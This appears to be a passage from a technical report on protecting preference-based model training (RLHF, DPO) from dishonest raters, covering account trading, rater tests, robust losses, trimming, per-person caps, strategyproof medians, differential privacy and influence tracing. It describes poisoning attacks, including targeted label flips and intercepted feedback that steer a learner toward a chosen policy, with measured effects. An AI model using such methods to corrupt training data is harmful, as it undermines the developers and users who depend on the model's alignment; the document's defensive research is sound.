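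Some of the countermeasures were crude. Landymore describes memos that called for rejecting or removing workers from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Business Insider reported in 2025 that another Scale AI document listed nearly 1,000 contractors whom the company had banned by mistake. The error rate is unknown because the total number of bans isn't public.

Banning an account may not remove the person behind it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, and on similar services. Pay depends on the worker's country, so people in low-wage countries buy or rent accounts registered in Europe or North America. The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, where one man said he obtained ten new accounts a day. Others offered to work on someone else's account for a share of the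 pay. One worker said the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half the earnings.

Much of this rests on what traders said about themselves, and some of them were cheating each other. The reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it. Outlier's checks do catch some people. A man who ran a team of workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates suspicious accounts, but did not directly say whether it can be certain that the person who signed up is the one doing the work.

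Every test in this section assumes that one account is one person, but in practice one person can spread their work over many accounts. Suppose someone makes 4,000 comparisons and reverses their answer on a fifth of them, and other raters also judge a tenth of the 4,000. If all the work is on one account, that account has 400 shared items, well above the 144 needed to catch the rater. If it is spread evenly over 40 accounts, each has only ten, which is far too few. A limit on ratings per account fails for the same reason, and one person could cast two of the three votes on a panel.

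Several people can also work under one account. Its reliability score then describes none of them, and two honest people with different tastes may fail a test of whether a rater makes the same choice twice. A dishonest buyer takes over the good record that an earlier user built up, including any trial that user passed. AlgorithmWatch found no one who used traded accounts to poison a model, but an attacker could buy many identities cheaply on this market.

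### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose one of 1,000 raters reverses a fifth of their judgements, and each rater has 144 shared items. The ordinary test at the 5% significance level will flag the rogue four times out of five, but it will also flag about 50 honest raters, so banning everyone it flags would remove those honest raters too.

Honest raters who see the task differently are the most likely to be mistaken for liars. Jha examined the 2,885 items in MultiPref on which the experts all agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these, so an expert working among crowdworkers could look like someone who lies about some items. In *TASTE* (2026), where two groups of five designers judged AI-generated graphics, one designer in each group accounted for most of the strongest disagreements. The paper suggests giving such a designer's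 ratings less weight or collecting a second round of ratings, rather than excluding the designer.

A missed rogue does the most damage on an obscure subject, where the developer also has the least evidence against anyone. If the test is weak, the developer can sensibly hold back the flagged person's ratings on that subject until someone else has judged the same items. A false alarm then means some extra ratings and a delay, but nobody loses their job.

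Developers can also filter individual ratings without deciding who is dishonest. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings on each item that agreed most with each other, and discarded the item if those three were far apart. When four or five people rate an item, this can remove a single lie on any subject, even if the liar's other ratings are honest. When only three people rate it, no rating can be dropped, so one extreme vote can get the whole item discarded. Wang and colleagues also removed every item that even one rater marked as having no valid answer. That rule keeps bad answers out of training but also lets one person delete honest ratings they dislike.

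## Can the training method limit what one rater can do?

A developer who can't identify the liar can still change how the model learns so that a few false ratings have little effect on it. This relies on an assumption about the ratings as a whole, such as how often labels are wrong or how many one person could corrupt, rather than a judgment about each rater. If the assumption is wrong, the method may not protect the model.

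### Correcting for random mistakes

If labels flip at random and the developer knows how often, training can undo the average effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this by replacing the DPO loss. With p as the flip rate,

corrected loss = ((1 − p) × loss(label as given) − p × loss(label reversed)) / (1 − 2p)

For a pair with a reward gap of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. With p at 0.1, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. If the rater meant A, the recorded label is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for the true label.

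The correction slows learning. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the policy's shortfall that is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2p), where p is the share of labels that flip. This factor is 1.25 when 10% of labels flip and 2.5 when 30% do. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many ratings to compensate in the first case and 6.3 times as many in the second.

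The method assumes that every label has the same probability p of being wrong. If A wins a fraction r of the ratings on a pair, the correction estimates its true rate as (r − p) / (1 − 2p), which is further from 50%. This works for random errors, which pull every rate towards 50%. But a targeted rater can push a rate past 50%, and the correction then moves it even further from its true value. Suppose lies have lowered A's rate on one topic from 80% to 40%. Correcting for 30% flips lowers it again to 25% and increases B's lead in reward from 0.41 to 1.10. Setting p to the rogue's overall share of labels doesn't help either. If that share is 0.5%, the correction changes 40% to 39.9%.

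An older variant, label smoothing, adds a little of the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this biases the result, but the bias also limits how strongly a lone rater can make the model prefer an answer. If one person supplies every rating on a subject and always picks B, ordinary training keeps strengthening the model's preference for B. With smoothing at 10%, the model still learns to prefer B, but the preference stops growing once the model gives B a 90% chance of winning.

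*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tested the loss correction against deliberately false labels. The researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons of Reddit replies, gave the method the true flip rate, and measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and one trained on clean labels. With random flips, the correction reduced the divergence from 0.041 under plain DPO to 0.010. When the researchers chose the flips to push the policy towards a target, the correction increased the divergence from 0.289 to 1.079.

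### Asking the same question many times

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, studies an attack on an online learner and a defence. The learner tries a behaviour and has people compare it m times with one fixed reference behaviour. It converts the win rate into a reward using the Bradley-Terry formula, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns from these rewards. The learner skips the comparisons when earlier answers already determine the reward closely enough.

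The attacker wants the learner to adopt a chosen policy and intercepts the answers before they reach the learner. They leave answers about that policy's behaviour unchanged. For any other behaviour, they replace each answer with a random one, drawn as if the behaviour had a reward of zero, the lowest possible. This makes the chosen policy look best to the learner, however bad it is.

This takes a limited number of false answers because the learner soon stops trying behaviour that looks worthless. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of altered answers is at most m times the number of trials the reinforcement learning algorithm needs. This limit grows with the square of the reward function's complexity and the square of the accuracy required, but not with how long the learner runs.

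The attack targeted a simulated agent that moved around an 11-by-11 grid. Moving right earned the highest average reward (0.8), and moving down earned the lowest (0.2). The agent learned to move right without interference, but the attack made it learn to move down instead.

This attacker controls everyone's answers, which no single rater does. The defence assumes a weaker one, who can alter at most C of the m answers about each behaviour. It raises every win rate w to

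w + (C / (C + m)) × (1 − w)

With m at 100 and C at 10, a win rate of 40% becomes 45% and one of 90% becomes 91%. The order of the behaviours stays the same, but those with low win rates get a larger increase, so the learner keeps trying them and may discover that a liar voted a good one down. If a liar votes a bad behaviour up instead, the adjustment raises its win rate further, and only a large m protects against this.

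In the grid test, the defended agent took the best action in 97.72% of 25 million cases despite the attack. The ordinary agent also scored 97.72% without an attack, and the two totals differed by only 104 actions.

The number of repetitions makes this result much less useful. For small C, the theory sets

m = 256 × d × ln(4d / δ) / (e² × s²)

where d is the complexity of the reward function, δ the accepted risk of failure, e the accepted error in the reward, and s the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. Yang and colleagues' settings are d = 605, δ = 0.01, e = 0.0025 and s = 0.196, which gives about 8 trillion comparisons for each behaviour. The attacker could alter a few million of these at most, or fewer than one in a million. That would hardly have moved the win rates even without the adjustment, and the paper does not report how the ordinary agent fares against so weak an attacker.

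This formula does not include C, so it requires the 8 trillion comparisons even if nobody attacks. Much of that number comes from using a worst-case proof, which gives a conservative estimate. Under ordinary sampling theory, about 7 million comparisons would be enough to measure one win rate to the same precision with 99% confidence. That is still hundreds of times the 20,000 choices in Asghari and colleagues' whole training run.

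If m people each vote once on an item, any one of them can shift its win rate by at most 1/m. To keep that shift to five percentage points or less, the developer needs at least 20 raters per item, so a small budget of 64 ratings per batch would cover only three items.

### Giving unfamiliar comparisons less weight

Other online methods ask each question once and limit how hard any one answer can pull. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, start from the fact that a false label does most harm where the learner knows least. Before each label arrives, their algorithm calculates u, a measure of how uncertain the learner still is about that kind of comparison, and sets

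weight = min(1, L / u)

where L is a fixed limit. If L is 0.1, a comparison with an uncertainty of 1 counts for a tenth, and one with an uncertainty of 0.05 counts in full. No label can then contribute more than L to the error in the estimate, and C false labels can't contribute more than L × C.

The theory measures regret, the total reward lost over T rounds by not choosing the best answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Di and colleagues' regret is at most

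(d / s) × (√T + C)

where d is the number of features and s is again the smallest slope of the curve. The √T part is the ordinary cost of learning. False labels start to dominate once there are more than √T of them, which is 100 in 10,000 rounds (1%) but 1,000 in a million (0.1%). Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm in this setting can avoid a cost proportional to C in the worst case. Better training can therefore reduce the harm from each lie but can't make a growing number of lies harmless.

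The bound is a poor guide to that harm. With 384 features and reward gaps of up to 3, d / s is about 8,500, so under the bound a single false label could do as much harm as thousands of bad answers.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, extend the method to a developer who cares about the worst outcomes, such as the worst fifth. If a is that fraction, the main terms of their regret bound are

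(d / s) × (√(T / a) + C / a)

When a is 0.2, the performance lost to ordinary learning rises by a factor of 2.2, but the performance lost to each false label rises by a factor of 5. A rater who lies about rare disasters can change both which policy looks best and which outcomes count as disasters.

In a small simulated decision problem with nine options, an attacker flipped 20 labels in 6,000 rounds, using one of four strategies. The weighted method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the strategy, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for an equally cautious method without the weights. The weighted method had lower regret in all ten trials against each strategy.

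However, a third method that ignored the possibility of lies sometimes lost less than either of them, because cautious methods spend more rounds on options that turn out to be bad. But with 80 flips, the range it gave for the true reward was wrong in every trial. Ni and Lai's method also needs an upper limit on the number of false labels in advance, which a developer rarely has.

In a chatbot, these weights would mainly reduce the effect of ratings on obscure subjects, where a lone rater has the most influence. They would also slow down learning from a sincere expert who is the first to rate such a subject. The weight depends on the comparison and not on who made it, so a rogue who keeps rating one subject makes it familiar, and their later lies count for more.

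### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* applies a similar approach to a fixed dataset. It studies a simplified form of DPO in which the policy is built from fixed features of each answer. There, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are, so the developer can calculate before training how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false.

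Trim-K removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage. A softer version keeps them but counts them less. The researchers also tried adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The table gives the distance from the clean policy in the experiment with 48,000 flipped comparisons out of 160,000. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Most damaging comparisons flipped | Flips chosen to reach a target |
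|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Loss correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack it did worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons and also removed many honest ones. Most of the protection against that attack came from the penalty, with a little from trimming. Two older methods designed for changes in the data rather than attacks did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107, but they ended up 0.09 to 0.10 from the clean policy even without an attack.

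The zeros for Trim-K in the first column apply when the developer knows there are no flips and sets K to 0. If the developer expects 48,000 flips and there are none, trimming alone moves the policy by 0.018.

One rater could not come close to corrupting 30% of the data. The researchers also tried smaller attacks on three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each. When they flipped 5% of the comparisons, plain DPO ended up 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean policy, while Trim-K with the penalty ended up further away, at 0.024 to 0.039. Trim-K with the penalty became clearly better than plain DPO only when 20% were flipped. By this measure, a developer worried about one rater with a few per cent of the data would have done better to keep plain DPO.

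That measure averages over ordinary prompts, though, so it could miss a change to one narrow subject. The main results also concern a simple model on top of fixed features. In a small test with a slightly more complex policy, trimming with the penalty also helped against a 30% attack, but the damage each flip could do changed during training.

Another way to trim is to leave out the ratings that the model fits worst during training. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applies this to systems with several interacting agents. If the clean data covers every relevant kind of behaviour, the remaining error grows roughly in proportion to the corrupted share. With weaker coverage, it grows with the square root of that share, so 1% of bad data can have an effect on the scale of 10%. Trimming can also discard ratings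 from sincere people with unusual tastes, because the model fits those badly too.

### Limiting each person's total influence

None of these methods takes into account which ratings came from the same person. A developer who records who gave each rating can limit each person's influence directly, by capping the number of their ratings or by clipping. To clip, the developer adds up the changes that one person's ratings would make to the model's weights and shrinks the total if it exceeds a limit. The developer can also estimate what each person prefers and combine the results with a median, or with a trimmed mean that drops the most extreme results.

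In the earlier batch of 64 comparisons on one choice between A and B, a rogue supplies 16 labels, always picks B and pulls with a total force of 14.4. In this example, the other 48 labels come from twelve honest raters, who each supply four and pick A 90% of the time.

A cap of four ratings per person reduces that pull to 3.6, and clipping each person's total at 1 reduces it to 1. The table shows where the prediction settles if every batch has the same mix. For the trimmed mean and the median, it shows the estimate from combining each rater's rate of choosing A.

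| Limit | With the rogue | Only the 12 honest raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 90% |
| At most four ratings each | 83.1% | 90% |
| Total pull clipped at 1 | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping the highest and lowest rater | 89.1% | 91.8% |
| Median rater | 100% in most batches | 100% in most batches |

Clipping also reduces the influence of an honest rater who happens to choose B twice, so it exaggerates the majority's preference, as the right-hand column shows. The median exaggerates it most. In about 80% of batches, at least seven honest raters choose A all four times, so the median rater appears never to choose B.

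The loss is greater when the raters really do disagree. If nine of the twelve always prefer A and three always prefer B, ordinary training settles on a model that prefers A 75% of the time. Clipping raises that to 92%, the trimmed mean to 80% and the median to 100%. All three methods therefore reduce or remove the influence of a quarter of the raters, even though those raters are answering honestly.

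These limits also depend on other people rating the same subject. If only the rogue annotator rates it, clipping slows the change but doesn't stop it, because every batch pushes the model in the same direction. A cap of four ratings per batch still allows 400 over 100 batches, so the cap has to cover the whole training run.

A strict cap can waste a lot of data. In Bai and colleagues' project, limiting each crowdworker to 1% of the original total would have discarded about 60% of the data, and each of the 20 busiest would still have supplied 2.5% of what remained. A cap might make an attack by an ordinary user harder. With a limit of 20 votes per account, Hillel and colleagues would have needed ten accounts to submit their 200 poisoned ratings, which is a small obstacle where people trade accounts.

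### Making lies unprofitable

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical case for a median. It proves that a single rater who misreports their preferences to get a policy they like better can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, including that rater, and this shifts the policy in a direction the rater does care about.

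Their alternative fits a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons and takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. It then allows for the uncertainty in those medians by choosing the policy that does best in the worst case. An exaggerated weight affects a median no more than a moderately high one does, so a rater gains little by lying.

A method that removed every reason to lie would perform much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, by a classic voting theorem, such a method would have to follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, it would achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters, or a twelfth with twelve raters. Their own method avoids this by allowing a small incentive to lie and assuming that policies can combine features freely.

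It also needs a great deal of data from each person. Leaving out constants, part of its error is

number of raters × √(d / ratings per rater)

With 20 raters and 384 features, each person would need to supply more than 150,000 comparisons to bring this below 1. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67. On an obscure subject, most people's reward models would have no data to learn from, so the median across models would stay near zero. That would block the liar, but also the one expert who knows the popular answer is wrong.

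### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from a trained model. The same guarantee limits what that person can do to the model. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it for a person's whole set of labels. Take two datasets that differ only in one person's labels. For any set of possible trained models,

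probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × (probability with the other) + δ

where ε is the privacy budget and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and training would produce a model with some bad behaviour 1% of the time, one person's labels can raise that to at most about 2.7%. The limit is weaker for behaviour that was already likely. A chance of 40% could rise to 78%.

Many methods limit the influence of each rating rather than each person. Someone who gives k ratings can then multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^(kε). With ε at 0.1 per rating, that factor is about 2.7 for ten ratings and 22,000 for 100 ratings, which is effectively no limit. To keep a person's total within ε, the limit for each rating must be ε / k.

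The simplest way to do this is to flip labels at random before training. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses this for both offline and online learning, with one privacy budget per label. When a person gives k ratings, the chance of keeping each label becomes

e^(ε/k) / (1 + e^(ε/k))

The table shows the result for ε = 1, with the number of ratings needed to measure a close preference as precisely as before.

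| Ratings per person | Chance of keeping a label | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times as many |
| 10 | 52.5% | 400 times |
| 100 | 50.25% | 40,000 times |

Zhang and colleagues show that with random flipping and a fixed number of people, collecting more ratings from each person increases the error, which doubles when the ratings quadruple. Their method averages each person's gradient, removes outliers and adds random noise to the result. Under this method, quadrupling the ratings halves the limit they prove on the error. It did better than other private methods at writing text with a chosen sentiment and at summarising. They designed and tested it to protect privacy and did not test whether it resists dishonest raters.

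The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's contribution. Among 10,000 raters it hardly matters, but among the 13 in the batch of 64, it would also hide much of the honest raters' feedback. This protection therefore obscures the most feedback in small teams, where one person has the most power.

Repeated updates weaken the guarantee, because the privacy budgets add up. If a developer updates daily with ε at 0.1 and the same person rates every day, the total reaches 3 after a month and the factor rises from 1.1 to 20. The guarantee also limits sincere raters as much as liars, even when a sincere rater is the only one to notice an error.

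### Tracing a bad update to a rater

A developer who doesn't want to limit everyone can look for the cause after something goes wrong. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a trained model would change without a particular rating, and they avoid the cost of retraining it each time. For a single reward gap, the estimate is

change in the gap ≈ (pull of the rating) / (curvature of the loss)

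The curvature measures how strongly the other ratings hold the gap in place. In the batch of 64 without any limits, the prediction settled at 67.5%. Each label for B had a pull of 0.675, which, divided by the curvature of 14, lowered the gap by about 0.05. The rogue's 16 labels together lowered it by 0.77, while the average honest rater raised it by 0.06. Adding up the scores by rater makes the rogue stand out clearly, even though an honest label for B has the same score as a lie.

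The estimate works best for small changes, and removing all 16 labels would widen the gap by 1.47, nearly twice the estimate. The score measures a rater's effect, not their honesty, so a sincere rater who had preferred B 16 times would get the same score. But the developer now has 16 ratings to examine instead of 64, and no minority has lost influence in the meantime.

In a real model, the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so developers have to approximate it. With a separate reward model, they also have to trace the rating's effect through reinforcement learning. In a live loop, a false rating also affects later ratings. An influence score calculated on the final dataset treats those later ratings as fixed, so it leaves out any damage that reached the model through other people's ratings.
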